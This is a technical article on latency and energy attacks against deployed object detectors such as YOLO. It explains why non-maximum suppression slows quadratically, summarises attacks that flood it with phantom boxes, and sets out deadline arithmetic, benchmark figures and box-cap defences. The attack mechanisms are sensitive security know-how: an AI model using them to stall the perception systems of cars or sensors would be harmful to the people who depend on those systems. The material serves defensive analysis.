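# Defences against energy and latency attacks on deployed vision models

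## How an input can make a vision model slow or costly

A latency attack on a computer vision model is an input, or a tampered copy of the model, meant to increase the time or computation that one inference (one run of the model on one input) takes. An energy attack raises the power that the inference draws. The two often occur together because extra arithmetic usually takes more time and power. They matter most where a model has limited time or battery power, as in a car's camera system or a remote sensor.

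Security researchers class energy and latency attacks as attacks on availability. They make the model take longer or use more energy to answer, but the answer may still be right, whereas an attack on integrity, or correctness, makes the answer wrong. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), contrasts latency attacks with classical denial of service, where an attacker floods a server with traffic. In a latency attack, one image of ordinary size can set off a disproportionate amount of work inside the model, so filters that count requests or check file sizes often let it through.

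Many vision networks do the same arithmetic on every image of a given size, whatever the image shows. The weak point in an object detector is therefore usually a step after the network.

### One frame through a detector

An object detector takes an image and returns rectangles, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. Most of the attack research uses YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how YOLOv3 lays three grids over the image, of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells, and predicts three boxes in every cell. This gives 10,647 candidate boxes, however many objects the image contains. Candidate boxes are the rectangles, with confidence scores, that the detector proposes before duplicates are removed.

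Nearly all of these boxes cover background. Each has an objectness score (the estimated probability that it contains any object) and a probability for each class. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the highest class probability and drops every box whose product falls below a confidence threshold. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) used the common YOLO default of 0.25, and about 80 candidates per frame passed it in tests on unmodified driving images.

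Those 80 still include duplicates. During training, detectors usually match several predicted boxes to one real object, as *Can’t Slow Me Down* (2025) explains, so a trained detector puts a cluster of boxes around each car. To tell duplicates from neighbours, the software measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = area of A ∩ B / area of A ∪ B

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Take two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2 pixels. They share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 5 pixels, they share 50 and cover 150, so the IoU is 0.33. At the usual YOLO threshold of 0.45, the first pair counts as one object and the second pair as two.

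Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is the step that removes the duplicates. The standard greedy version works like this:

1. Sort the boxes that passed the confidence threshold by score, highest first.
2. Move the top box to the output list.
3. Compute the IoU of that box with every box still waiting, and discard each one above the overlap threshold.
4. Go back to step 2 with what is left, and stop when nothing is left.

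Many systems, including driving systems, then pass the surviving boxes to a multi-object tracker, which gives each object a persistent identity from frame to frame. Gu and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which the tracker predicts where each known object should now be, matches new detections to those predictions, starts a new track for each unmatched detection, and removes tracks that have gone unseen for a number of frames.

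### Why the cost of NMS is quadratic

Suppose n boxes pass the confidence threshold and no two of them overlap enough to count as duplicates. Each round then removes only the box it selected. The first round makes n − 1 comparisons, the second n − 2, and so on down to one:

(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

In the worst case, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 20,000 boxes require just under 200 million, so 200 times as many boxes need about 40,000 times as many comparisons. Shapira and colleagues call the worst case factorial, but the rule they state, in which each round has one fewer box, gives this quadratic sum. Papers on faster suppression also report quadratic growth. *PSRR-MaxpoolNMS* (2021) splits the greedy algorithm's complexity into a sorting term, N log N, and a comparison term, N².

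The simple loop does the least computation when all n boxes are near-copies of one another, because the first round keeps one box and discards the rest after n − 1 comparisons. In a literal implementation of the four steps, the amount of computation therefore depends on both how many boxes enter and how many survive each round.

GPU implementations behave differently. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, analysed the version in common deep learning frameworks, which fills in a table of the overlap between every pair of boxes and only then starts to prune. Discarding duplicates saves little by that stage, because the software has already done the comparisons. They model the time as

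T = s(n² + bn)

where n is the number of boxes that enter NMS, b is the number that leave it, and s is a constant fitted to the hardware. If every box survives, b equals n and the time is 2sn². If almost none survive, it is about sn². The number of survivors can therefore change the time by a factor of two at most. The number of boxes entering has far more leverage, and in their synthetic tests it raised the time by a factor of up to 20. With few boxes, fixed overheads swamp the quadratic term and NMS takes a roughly constant time, which helps explain why benchmark runs on ordinary images gave little cause to study it.

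*ASAP-NMS* (2020) notes that some detectors run non-maximum suppression (NMS) separately for each class, in time that grows quadratically with the number of boxes in the class. Boxes spread evenly over k classes then need only about n²/(2k) comparisons, so an attacker can slow the detector more by putting all the boxes in one class. Shapira and colleagues found that an attack aimed at a single class slowed class-by-class NMS far more than an untargeted attack did. A newer implementation shifts the boxes of each class by a different offset, so that boxes of different classes never overlap, and processes them all in one pass. Targeting a single class made almost no difference against that version.

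The number of boxes the network can propose limits how much work such an input can cause. Chen and colleagues give this number as 25,200 for the YOLOv5 models they attacked and 8,400 for YOLOv8. A third of the boxes means about a ninth of the comparisons in the worst case, so the choice of detector can reduce the worst case considerably even without a defence.

### Other places where the image sets the cost

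Gu and colleagues see one pattern behind many latency attacks, in which a stage needs more computation as some internal count rises, and the input inflates that count. For NMS, the count is the number of boxes above the threshold. Trackers, early exits, token pruning and zero-skipping have other counts that an input can inflate.

A tracker with M existing tracks and N new detections typically builds a table of M × N possible matches, then solves an assignment problem over it. The computation can grow with the cube of the larger of M and N. Unlike detection, tracking relies on memory of earlier frames, so false detections in one frame start false tracks that persist and enlarge the table for later frames. SlowTrack, an attack on camera-based driving systems, exploits this build-up. Using a detector without NMS does not rule out such delays. *TrackFlood* (2026) reports that an attack on these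 detectors moves the delay to the tracker behind them.

A classifier with early exits checks its confidence at points partway through the network and, if the confidence is high enough, answers without running the remaining layers, so easy images need less computation. The DeepSloth attack keeps the confidence low at every exit, which forces the image through the whole network. Some vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches, called tokens) save computation by dropping tokens that seem uninformative, and an attack can make them keep every token. Both kinds of attack mostly undo these savings, so the computation rises towards that of the full network, with no quadratic step to multiply it.

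Finally, an input can increase the energy used by the arithmetic itself. Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero, and many networks produce a lot of zeros between layers. Sponge examples, the attack that opened this line of research, reduce the number of zeros and so raise the energy an inference takes. The effect depends heavily on the hardware, since ordinary GPU code generally does not skip scattered zeros. It also depends on the network. Shapira and colleagues first tried the sponge method on YOLO's layers, but it failed because the great majority of activations are already non-zero for most images. They then turned to non-maximum suppression (NMS).

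### Three attacks that fill NMS with phantom boxes

Before anyone set out to exploit NMS, *BlitzNet* (2017), a paper on a real-time detector, reported that NMS sometimes became the bottleneck on ordinary images, for classes with many candidate boxes. The attacks deliberately cause the same problem by creating phantom boxes, which are candidate boxes where there is no object. A YOLO detector produces a fixed number of proposals, so the attack works by raising the scores of background boxes until they pass the confidence threshold.

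Wang and colleagues published Daedalus in 2019 as an attack on correctness and did not set out to measure delay. The attack raises the confidence of the boxes and shrinks them until they no longer overlap, so NMS has no duplicates to discard and the output fills with false detections. In their tests on YOLOv3, up to 99.9% of the reported boxes were false.

Phantom Sponges (Shapira et al., 2022) uses a similar mechanism to slow the model down. It also pushes background boxes over the threshold and makes them small, but it adds a third aim, to preserve the detections of real objects. It produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that is computed once and works on any frame of a video stream.

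Overload introduced a simpler attack in 2023. Chen and colleagues had found that processing time depends mainly on how many boxes enter NMS, so they dropped the terms for box size and overlap and raised only confidence, giving extra weight to parts of the image that had few boxes so far. On the small YOLOv5s model, the attack produced more than 20,000 phantom boxes per image, out of a maximum of 25,200, for over 90% of the test images.

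### What the attacker must know and control

All three attacks were designed for an attacker who has the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. The attacker computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the scores of thousands of boxes, adjusts the pixels slightly to strengthen the attack, and repeats. Grey-box attackers know the architecture but not the exact weights, and black-box attackers see only the outputs or the response time. Chen and colleagues concede that the white-box setting may seem impractical outside the laboratory.

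Needing white-box access may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because many projects run the same public models. Wang and colleagues examined 1,696 object detection projects on GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven detectors, many with the same downloadable weights. An attacker who correctly guesses which model a project uses has white-box access without stealing the model.

An attacker who guesses the wrong model may cause no slowdown. When Shapira and colleagues ran a perturbation made for YOLOv5s on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, ten or fewer candidates reached non-maximum suppression (NMS) and neither model slowed down. Chen and colleagues saw no transfer even between different sizes of YOLOv5. Training one perturbation against several models can work, but the target must be one of them. Shapira and colleagues trained a perturbation on all three YOLO versions, and it sent between 11,800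 and 14,500 candidates into NMS on each. *Latency NMS Attacks*, an independent re-test of published attacks, found that they did not transfer to other models, whether from the same family or a different one. According to Gu and colleagues, universal patterns in the re-test also failed on a new dataset, even when both datasets were of driving scenes.

This evidence suggests that an attacker mainly needs the exact model and its settings, at least for the attacks that anyone has re-tested. It does not rule out black-box attacks. Gu and colleagues describe one that assembles phantom objects from parts collected beforehand. It produced these objects on a commercial image-recognition service, but the evaluation did not time the service.

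An attacker's control over the input is separate from their knowledge of the model. A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera and before the model, so the attacker needs access to the video feed or permission to upload images. Chen and colleagues needed about three minutes to prepare a batch of 16 images on a data-centre GPU, and when they ran Daedalus, ten images took about 145 minutes. Both methods are too slow to run live on each frame. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is computed once, in advance.

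Physical attacks place the pattern in front of the camera. Wang and colleagues printed Daedalus perturbations as posters and showed that they worked indoors. They optimised the perturbations over video of the scene, with random zooms and rotations, so that the pattern would survive a change of viewpoint. Other groups have used projectors. Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the pattern has to survive printing or projection, lighting, distance and the camera itself, so success with a digital file is weak evidence that the pattern will work physically.

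An attacker can also tamper with the model instead of the images. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) describes changing a small number of stored parameters through row-hammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Poisoning the training data can have a related effect, producing a detector that behaves normally until an image contains a chosen trigger. Defences that inspect incoming images for manipulation cannot detect the bit-flip attack because it does not alter the images.

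### Why watching accuracy can miss the attack

Teams that deploy detectors commonly judge them by accuracy, which a latency attack can leave partly intact. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026), on a backdoor in detectors for event-based cameras, warns that evaluation centred on accuracy has trouble detecting attacks that preserve the outputs. The attack in *Phantom Sponges* preserves many of the original detections by learning a perturbation that puts phantom boxes near the edges of the frame, over sky or roadside, where real objects seldom appear in driving footage. In its balanced setting, about 9,000 candidates reached NMS, and the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before.

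That share falls as the attack gets stronger, and none of these tests combined near-maximum load with intact detections. With a larger perturbation and no effort to protect the real detections, 19,200 candidates reached NMS and only 18% of the original objects survived. The hiding trick also relies on the regular layout of road scenes. On PASCAL VOC, a general photograph collection, the balanced setting kept 72% of the objects but sent only about 3,000 candidates into NMS.

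The 77% is recall, the share of the original objects still found, which ignores false boxes. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors, also penalises false boxes. *Can’t Slow Me Down* reports that a Phantom Sponges attack of moderate strength lowered the mAP of an undefended YOLOv5s from about 73% to 64.2%, and that one at the highest strength tested lowered it to 7.5%. A team tracking mAP on attacked frames would notice the stronger attack at once.

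Operators can't measure mean average precision (mAP) on a deployed camera's images, because those images have no labels. They measure it before release on a test set of clean images, meaning images that nobody has attacked. A model with a hidden trigger can score normally on that test, and so can a model whose altered parameters affect only the running time. Operators can measure the time per frame and the number of boxes entering non-maximum suppression (NMS) without labels. Under the balanced Phantom Sponges setting, the number of boxes rose from about 80 to about 9,000.

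## When extra computation becomes a missed deadline

Sending 9,000 boxes into NMS instead of 80 harms a real-time system only if the results arrive too late to use. That depends on how long NMS normally takes, how long the rest of the pipeline takes and when the results are due. An operator can use those figures to calculate how much work a defence may let through.

### How much one stage can slow down

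Suppose a system normally processes a frame in time T and must finish by a deadline D. One stage, such as NMS, accounts for a share f of T, and an attack makes that stage A times slower. The stage used to take fT and now takes AfT, so the total becomes

T + fT(A − 1) = T × (1 + f(A − 1))

The system misses its deadline only when this total exceeds D. Solving for A gives the condition that Gu and colleagues use:

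A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

If a system normally processes a frame in 20 ms and spends 10% of that time on NMS, NMS takes 2 ms. A 30 ms deadline leaves 10 ms of slack, so NMS can grow to 12 ms, six times its normal time, before a frame is late. According to Gu and colleagues, a refinement of Phantom Sponges raised NMS time by up to 550% on a small YOLOv5 model, to 6.5 times its normal time (A = 6.5). An increase that large would make the frame in this example take 31 ms and miss the deadline by 1 ms. With a deadline of 33.3 ms, the interval between frames at 30 frames per second, the same attack would make no frame late.

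An attack that greatly slows one stage can slow the whole pipeline much less. SlowTrack slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 453.8, but the whole camera pipeline by an average factor of 28.4. These figures are consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the pipeline's time, though this is a rough estimate because both factors are averages.

The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. A stage that runs alongside a slower one adds less to the total. For the normal time T, the time of a slow clean frame is a safer choice than the average. If clean frames average 20 ms but a crowded street takes 26 ms, the slack in that street is 4 ms rather than 10. An attacked frame can still take longer than the slowest clean frame, because the attacker controls how much work the input creates.

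### How many boxes fit in the time available

NMS software can't limit A directly, but it can limit the number of boxes. *Can’t Slow Me Down* models NMS time as the sum of two costs. The comparisons between boxes take time proportional to n², where n is the number of boxes entering, and moving data between the GPU and the CPU takes time proportional to n. Write a for the comparison time per squared box, b for the transfer time per box, and R for the time left for NMS once everything else in the frame has had its share. The largest safe number of boxes is the positive solution of

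an² + bn = R

which is

n = (−b + √(b² + 4aR)) / (2a)

Suppose a is 10⁻⁶ ms, b is 10⁻³ ms and R is 20 ms. The square root is 0.009, and the answer is 0.008 / 0.000002, or 4,000 boxes. With that many boxes, comparisons take 16 ms and transfers take 4 ms, which together use the 20 ms available.

The formula printed in *Can't Slow Me Down* does not follow from the paper's own timing model. It has a minus sign inside the square root where there should be a plus, and it omits the −b in front. With the numbers above, it requires the square root of a negative number. It gives a real answer only when R is at most 0.25 ms, and even then the permitted number of boxes falls as the available time rises. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's measured timings, but anyone setting a limit should use the solution given here.

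Operators have to measure a and b on their own device, for example by running NMS on artificial sets with different numbers of boxes and fitting a curve to the times. They need to include large sets, because fixed overheads hide the quadratic growth in small ones. *Can’t Slow Me Down* found that comparisons were the bottleneck on Nvidia's small Jetson boards, while desktop GPUs spent most of the time moving data to and from the CPU. Extra GPU cores therefore reduce a but do little for b. The paper also reports that Phantom Sponges and Overload pushed frame times past 33.3 ms on A100 data-centre GPUs, and attributes this to memory bandwidth shared between users. On shared hardware, operators should measure while other users' jobs are running.

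*Can't Slow Me Down* applies its limit to the expected number of boxes. Individual frames can still exceed 4,000 boxes when the expected count is below that, so a system that must meet every deadline needs a limit that holds for each frame.

### The most boxes a detector can propose

The ceilings of 8,400 boxes for YOLOv8 and 25,200 for YOLOv5 follow from the size of the image. At 640 × 640 pixels, both detectors use three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide:

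80 × 80 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 8,400 cells

YOLOv8 predicts one box per grid cell and YOLOv5 predicts three. The maximum number of boxes grows with the number of pixels. At 1280 × 1280, it is 33,600 for YOLOv8 and 100,800 for YOLOv5, four times as many as at 640 × 640, and the worst-case number of comparisons between boxes is sixteen times as high. An operator who raises the resolution to see distant objects therefore also increases the amount of computation an attacker can force.

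NMS alone can make a frame late only if the ceiling is above the hardware limit. The example machine can handle 4,000 boxes in 20 ms, and both ceilings exceed this limit. Processing 8,400 boxes would take about 79 ms, and 25,200 would take about 660 ms.

### Slowdowns measured on undefended detectors

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) provides figures for every quantity in these formulas. Its attack, Groundswell, computes a universal perturbation for driving images and applies it only to the top and bottom of the frame. Xia, Gao and Shi found that the middle 30% of the image contained over 71% of the objects, so leaving that band unchanged preserves many of the real detections. A setting controls how much of the middle is left unchanged.

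They ran the attack on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU, with 640 × 640 images and the usual YOLO thresholds.

| Detector and attack setting | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Whole frame | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, clean | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5s, most objects spared | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64.3% |
| YOLOv5s, intermediate | 17,300 | 23.8 ms | 38.4 ms | 38.2% |
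| YOLOv5s, strongest | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18.1% |
| YOLOv8s, clean | 52 | 1.5 ms | 12.8 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv8s, strongest | 6,400 | 5.2 ms | 18.2 ms | 21.2% |

Xia and colleagues describe their strongest result on YOLOv5s as a more than 300-fold increase in boxes, but the increase in the table is 188-fold. Processing the whole frame took 2.7 times as long.

They set the deadline at 30 ms, which they take to be the requirement for highly automated driving. On clean images NMS takes 11% of the 15.2 ms, so by the slack formula it must slow by a factor of 9.7 before the frame is late. The setting that spares most objects slowed NMS by a factor of 6.8 and met the deadline, while the intermediate setting slowed it by a factor of 14 and missed. The same team also ran Phantom Sponges, which sent 15,500 boxes to NMS and took 29.3 ms per frame, and an adapted version of Overload, which sent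 15,400 and took 31.0 ms. The machine can therefore handle roughly 15,000 boxes within the deadline. YOLOv8 can't propose that many, so an attack on its NMS would not make this machine miss 30 ms.

The supplement to *Can't Slow Me Down* reports tests of Overload on slower hardware, against detectors converted to TensorRT, Nvidia's software for faster inference. The times below are for models without the paper's adversarial training.

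| Device | YOLOv5s, clean | YOLOv5s, attacked | YOLOv8s, clean | YOLOv8s, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 Ti Super (desktop) | 6.3 ms | 28.6 ms | 2.9 ms | 4.0 ms |
| GTX 1650 Ti (laptop) | 14.1 ms | 64.9 ms | 13.8 ms | 16.0 ms |
| Jetson Orin NX (embedded) | 19.2 ms | 87.7 ms | 18.2 ms | 21.7 ms |
| Jetson Xavier NX (embedded) | 30.8 ms | 418.5 ms | 42.2 ms | 45.7 ms |

At 30 frames per second, the attack made YOLOv5s late on every device except the desktop card. It caused no new missed deadlines for YOLOv8s, which was already too slow on the Xavier NX with clean images. The slowdown factor alone is a poor guide to whether a frame will be late. On the desktop card, the attack slowed YOLOv5s by a factor of 4.5, but the frame still finished within the 33.3 ms allowed. At 60 frames per second, which allows 16.7 ms per frame, it would have missed the deadline.

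Chen and colleagues originally reported that Overload could make YOLOv5 take ten times as long to process a single image on an Nvidia NX board. A different group later measured a 13.6-fold slowdown on the Xavier NX and about a 4.5-fold slowdown on each of the other three devices.

These results matter more for a video stream than for one frame, because a universal perturbation slows every image. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 33.3 ms and each frame takes 41.4 ms to process, as it does under the strongest Groundswell setting. If the system queues the frames, it falls 8.1 ms further behind with each one, and after 30 frames its results are about a quarter of a second late. If it discards frames to keep up, it processes about 24 of the 30 that arrive each second. For this reason, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting how many frames are late, how late they are and how many are late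 in a row.

### The re-test that found little practical effect

*Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) is much more sceptical, calling published attacks in their current form "just fantasy". It introduces EVADE, a framework for testing whether these attacks work under realistic conditions. In its tests, the attacks did not produce the slowdowns claimed for them, and the delays stayed within what downstream tasks could tolerate.

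Gu and colleagues report testing the four NMS attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a refinement of Phantom Sponges. They generated 114 sets of attacked images and used 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three export formats and three image datasets. They also tested three defences, including a limit on final detections.

The attacks did not transfer to other models and datasets, which is the more direct of the paper's two main results. However, the perturbations still worked after the same model was converted to a different export format. Overload's also worked after INT8 quantisation, which stores the model's numbers in 8 bits to save time and memory. Converting or compressing a model is therefore not a reliable way to protect it.

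The evidence on timing is less direct, because the researchers didn't time every attack on every platform. They measured how long NMS took on each platform with artificial sets of boxes, then compared those curves with application deadlines of 100 to 500 ms. They concluded that no YOLO model could propose enough boxes to exceed the deadlines on GPUs. On CPUs, attacks on YOLOv5 could reach a threshold of 2 seconds, while attacks on YOLOv8 would stay under 500 ms because the maximum number of boxes it can propose is lower. When they ran the attacks, they counted the boxes leaving NMS, which the software limits to 300 by default. That count doesn't show how many boxes entered NMS or how long it took.

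EVADE also left out DetStorm, which has one of the strongest published results. This attack, from *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* by Muller, Song and colleagues, uses a projector to create phantom objects, and Gu and colleagues cite delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Monteuuis and Petit worked on both EVADE and DetStorm. EVADE excluded the attack because its code was not public, and argued without testing that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges. When Xia and colleagues ran DetStorm digitally on YOLOv5s, it sent 19,800 boxes to NMS and the frame took 41.1 ms. A delay of several seconds therefore probably involved a much slower processor, different NMS code or delays in other stages.

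### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement is about the deadline. Xia and colleagues use 30 ms, *Can't Slow Me Down* uses 33.3 ms, and EVADE uses 100 to 500 ms. The slowest frame that Xia and colleagues report, 46.4 ms on an RTX 3080, misses their deadline but takes less than half of EVADE's shortest one. Their measurements also support EVADE's conclusion about GPUs. Extrapolating from their time for 19,000 boxes suggests that a frame on the RTX 3090 would pass 100 ms only if NMS had to process more than 30,000 boxes, and YOLOv5 can propose only 25,200. Gu and colleagues point out that no level of driving automation has a single deadline for perception, since the acceptable delay depends on factors such as speed, braking distance and the sensor's frame rate. The short and long deadlines can therefore both be reasonable, for different systems.

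The limit on how many boxes a detector can pass to NMS explains much of the difference between YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, but not all of it. Based on the number of box comparisons alone, an attack should add about nine times as much time to YOLOv5 as to YOLOv8. On the Jetson Orin NX, however, Overload added 68.5 ms to YOLOv5s and only 3.5 ms to YOLOv8s, a ratio of about 20. The attack may have filled less of YOLOv8's capacity, so a better attack could add more delay. If about 20,000 boxes entered NMS on YOLOv5s, as in the original Overload tests, then a full 8,400 on YOLOv8s would add about 12 ms. With TensorRT, the frame would take about 30 ms and just meet a 33.3 ms deadline. With ONNX, a common format in which the same model took 30.1 ms on clean images, it would take about 42 ms and miss the deadline. This rough estimate suggests that YOLOv8's lower limit is not enough protection on every embedded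 board.

The processor makes a similarly large difference. Overload added 22 ms on the desktop card and 388 ms on the Xavier NX, with the same detector and inference software. The Xavier figure is hard to reconcile with EVADE's conclusion that GPUs stay below 100 ms, unless NMS ran on the board's CPU in that test. The Xavier NX has 384 GPU cores, compared with 1,024 on the Orin NX, so a conclusion drawn from faster GPUs may not apply to it.

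Faster software for the network does little to reduce the delay that the attack adds. On the Orin NX, switching from ONNX to TensorRT cut YOLOv5s's clean time from 30.3 to 19.2 ms, but the time added by Overload fell only from 70.5 to 68.5 ms. The conversion covered only the network, so NMS ran outside the accelerated part. The researchers also found that TensorRT's own NMS component slows down as the number of boxes rises. The conversion does leave 11 ms more for the attack to use up before a frame is late.

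Several settings affect the number of boxes, regardless of the hardware. Gu and colleagues list the input resolution, the confidence threshold, any limit on boxes entering NMS and the choice of NMS code, and note that the original attack papers did not report them. Without these settings, a slowdown factor is little use for predicting the slowdown on another installation.

The delay also depends on the strength of the attack. Xia and colleagues and *Can't Slow Me Down* both allowed a total perturbation of 70, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over a 640 × 640 colour image with values from 0 to 1, this perturbation would change every colour value by about 16 levels out of 255. *Can't Slow Me Down* found that attacks at strengths of 10 and 20 were too weak to create phantom boxes. At 70, Overload also reduced the mean average precision of YOLOv5s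 to 4.5%, so the large delays came from a detector that was no longer producing useful results.

Ordinary changes in the scene can also reduce the effect. Xia and colleagues trained a perturbation that created about 15,500 boxes at normal brightness, close to the most their machine could handle. When they darkened the images by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the number fell to 6,132. Training the perturbation on images of varying brightness raised this to 9,555, but a frame with that many boxes would still take well under 30 ms on the RTX 3090. These tests were all digital. Their paper proposes delivering the pattern with a projector or a sticker on the camera lens, but they did not optimise it for either.

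There is less disagreement about transfer than the papers' wording suggests. The material published with Groundswell claims that its results transfer across YOLOv5s, YOLOv8s and YOLOv11s, but its instructions are to train a new perturbation for each model. This shows that the method works on all three, but not that a single perturbation does, so EVADE's finding still stands. That finding doesn't count against Groundswell as Xia and colleagues present it, because they assume the attacker already has the exact model.

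*TrackFlood* cites EVADE's results as a reason to measure every figure on the device that will run the system, and to report moderate attacks separately from extreme ones. An operator can do the same by measuring the clean frame time under load, the NMS time at the detector's ceiling, and the deadline. These attacks pose little risk to a system running YOLOv8 on a desktop GPU with 100 ms to respond, but one running public YOLOv5 weights on a Jetson board at 30 frames per second can miss its deadline on every attacked frame.

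## Limits on the number of candidate boxes

The most direct remedy for a system in that position is to limit how many boxes the software handles. Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. An admission cap limits the items that enter an expensive step, so it bounds the work that step can do. An emission cap limits the results passed to the next step, but the step that produced them may have finished all its work before the cap applies.

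An operator who needs NMS to finish on time needs an admission cap, usually a pre-NMS top-k that passes only the k highest-confidence candidates to NMS. An emission cap, which limits the number of boxes output after NMS, can give some protection to the tracker behind the detector. Detection software often offers both limits under similar names, so the operator has to check where in the code each one applies.

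### The order of operations in Ultralytics code

Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, publishes the source of its NMS function. The current version takes these steps for each image:

1. Drop every box whose highest class score is not above `conf_thres`, which is 0.25 by default.
2. Label each remaining box with its most likely class, and drop any class the operator has not asked for.
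3. If more than `max_nms` boxes remain, sort them by score and keep only the top `max_nms`. The default is 30,000.
4. Shift each class by a different offset and run NMS on all the boxes in one pass.
5. Keep the first `max_det` results, which are the ones with the highest scores. The default is 300.

Step 3 limits how many boxes enter non-maximum suppression, and step 5 limits how many come out. With default settings, normally only the step 5 limit has any effect. At 640 × 640 pixels, neither YOLOv5 nor YOLOv8 can propose as many as 30,000 boxes, so Gu and colleagues conclude that the step 3 limit, `max_nms`, never takes effect.

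At 1280 × 1280 pixels, YOLOv8 can propose 33,600 boxes, so the 30,000-box cap can remove 3,600 of them. The `multi_label` option, off by default, can also push the number past 30,000, because it enters a box once for every class that scores above the threshold. If each of the 8,400 boxes YOLOv8 proposes at 640 × 640 pixels had four such classes, there would be 33,600 candidates. Chen and colleagues designed Overload to raise the scores of less likely classes too, because detectors can allow several labels for one object.

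The default `max_nms` cap of 30,000 boxes still allows about 450 million comparisons. An operator has to lower the cap substantially for it to help against a latency attack.

Roboflow, which makes software for running vision models, documents a maximum of 3,000 candidate detections and a separate maximum of 300 detections for its NMS function. With 3,000 boxes, NMS makes at most about 4.5 million comparisons. In MMDetection, a research toolbox, a setting called `max_num` keeps the top boxes left after NMS, according to OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.core.post_processing.bbox_nms*. An older version of MMCV, the library that MMDetection is built on, also finishes NMS before shortening the list, so lowering `max_num` in that code does not speed up NMS.

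### What each limit saves

Suppose an attack sends 20,000 candidates to NMS and no two overlap enough to count as duplicates. The table gives the most comparisons the simple greedy algorithm can make and the most boxes the next stage can receive.

| Limit | Comparisons | Boxes sent on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 199,990,000 | 20,000 |
| Top 1,000 before NMS | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| Stop NMS once it has kept 300 | just under 6 million | 300 |
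| Finish NMS, then keep 300 | 199,990,000 | 300 |
| Top 1,000 before NMS, then keep 300 | 499,500 | 300 |

The third and fourth rows produce the same 300 boxes. Greedy NMS picks boxes in order of score, so later steps cannot change its first 300 choices. Stopping after 300 choices is therefore as accurate as finishing the run and truncating the output. An algorithm that stops after K choices makes fewer than K × n comparisons, where n is the number of input boxes. For K = 300 and n = 20,000, that is fewer than 6 million.

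The usual NMS software does not stop early. Ultralytics normally calls the NMS routine in torchvision, a standard PyTorch library, and Gu and colleagues point out that this routine works out the full set of surviving boxes first. If torchvision is not loaded, Ultralytics uses its own routine, which is documented as NMS "with early termination". That description is misleading, because the loop still continues until no boxes remain. The shortcut only skips part of the overlap calculation when the selected box overlaps no other.

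Stopping early would also save much less on a GPU, where it could shorten only the discarding of boxes and not the comparisons that come first. Under the timing model of Chen and colleagues, it would save at most half the time, and their measurements on a Jetson NX board suggest a much smaller saving. They varied the overlap threshold to change how many boxes survived. One attacked image took 265.6 ms when 692 of the 24,264 boxes entering NMS survived. Another took 275.5 ms, with all 24,138 boxes surviving.

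An admission cap shortens both parts. On the example machine from the deadline calculation, NMS takes 420 ms with 20,000 boxes and 2 ms with the top 1,000. The software still has to filter and sort all 20,000, but sorting takes only about 290,000 comparisons of single scores, each much faster than an overlap calculation.

The cap also limits memory use. For rotated boxes, which some detectors use for aerial images, the Ultralytics code builds a table of the overlap between every pair of boxes. At four bytes per entry, the table takes 1.6 GB for 20,000 boxes and 4 MB for 1,000.

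These savings are calculated. Gu and colleagues note that measurements of NMS time under attack at different pre-NMS limits are still missing. The closest substitute is Chen and colleagues' timings, because their attack created fewer phantom boxes on some images than on others. Each timing below is for a single image processed by YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5 model, on the Jetson NX.

| Boxes entering NMS | Time for the whole frame |
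|---|---|
| 22 (clean image) | 11.5 ms |
| 5,893 | 14.7 ms |
| 11,925 | 22.6 ms |
| 16,405 | 39.8 ms |
| 22,363 | 128.9 ms |
| 21,947 | 226.7 ms |

On this board, a cap of about 6,000 would probably have limited the added delay to a few milliseconds. However, the number of boxes does not fully determine the time. In the last two rows, almost the same number of boxes entered NMS, yet one image took nearly 100 ms longer. An operator should therefore time a proposed cap on the actual device, with a full list of boxes, before relying on it.

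### EVADE's test of the detection limit

The published test of a box limit against several NMS attacks used `max_det`, which caps the number of boxes the model outputs. *Latency NMS Attacks*, the EVADE paper, reports that lowering `max_det` from 300 to 10 was one of three successful defences. Gu and colleagues report that the number of output boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8 across the four attacks tested.

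The code applies `max_det` after NMS has finished, so lowering it from 300 to 10 does not change the number of boxes entering NMS or the comparisons between them. The measurement therefore does not show that NMS ran faster. Its result was also almost certain in advance, because the function can return at most 10 boxes however many phantom boxes the attack creates.

The test shows that an emission cap controls how many boxes the next stage receives. One setting worked against four attacks with different designs, and the software didn't have to recognise any of them. In a tracker, though, the cap limits only the new detections in each frame, not the tracks left over from earlier frames.

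Even in this test, the lower setting also removed some ordinary detections, reducing the count on clean images from 6 boxes to 5. EVADE set the cap at 10 to match the largest number of objects in individual images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A busy junction can easily contain more than ten vehicles and pedestrians, and a detector with this cap would report only the ten detections with the highest confidence scores.

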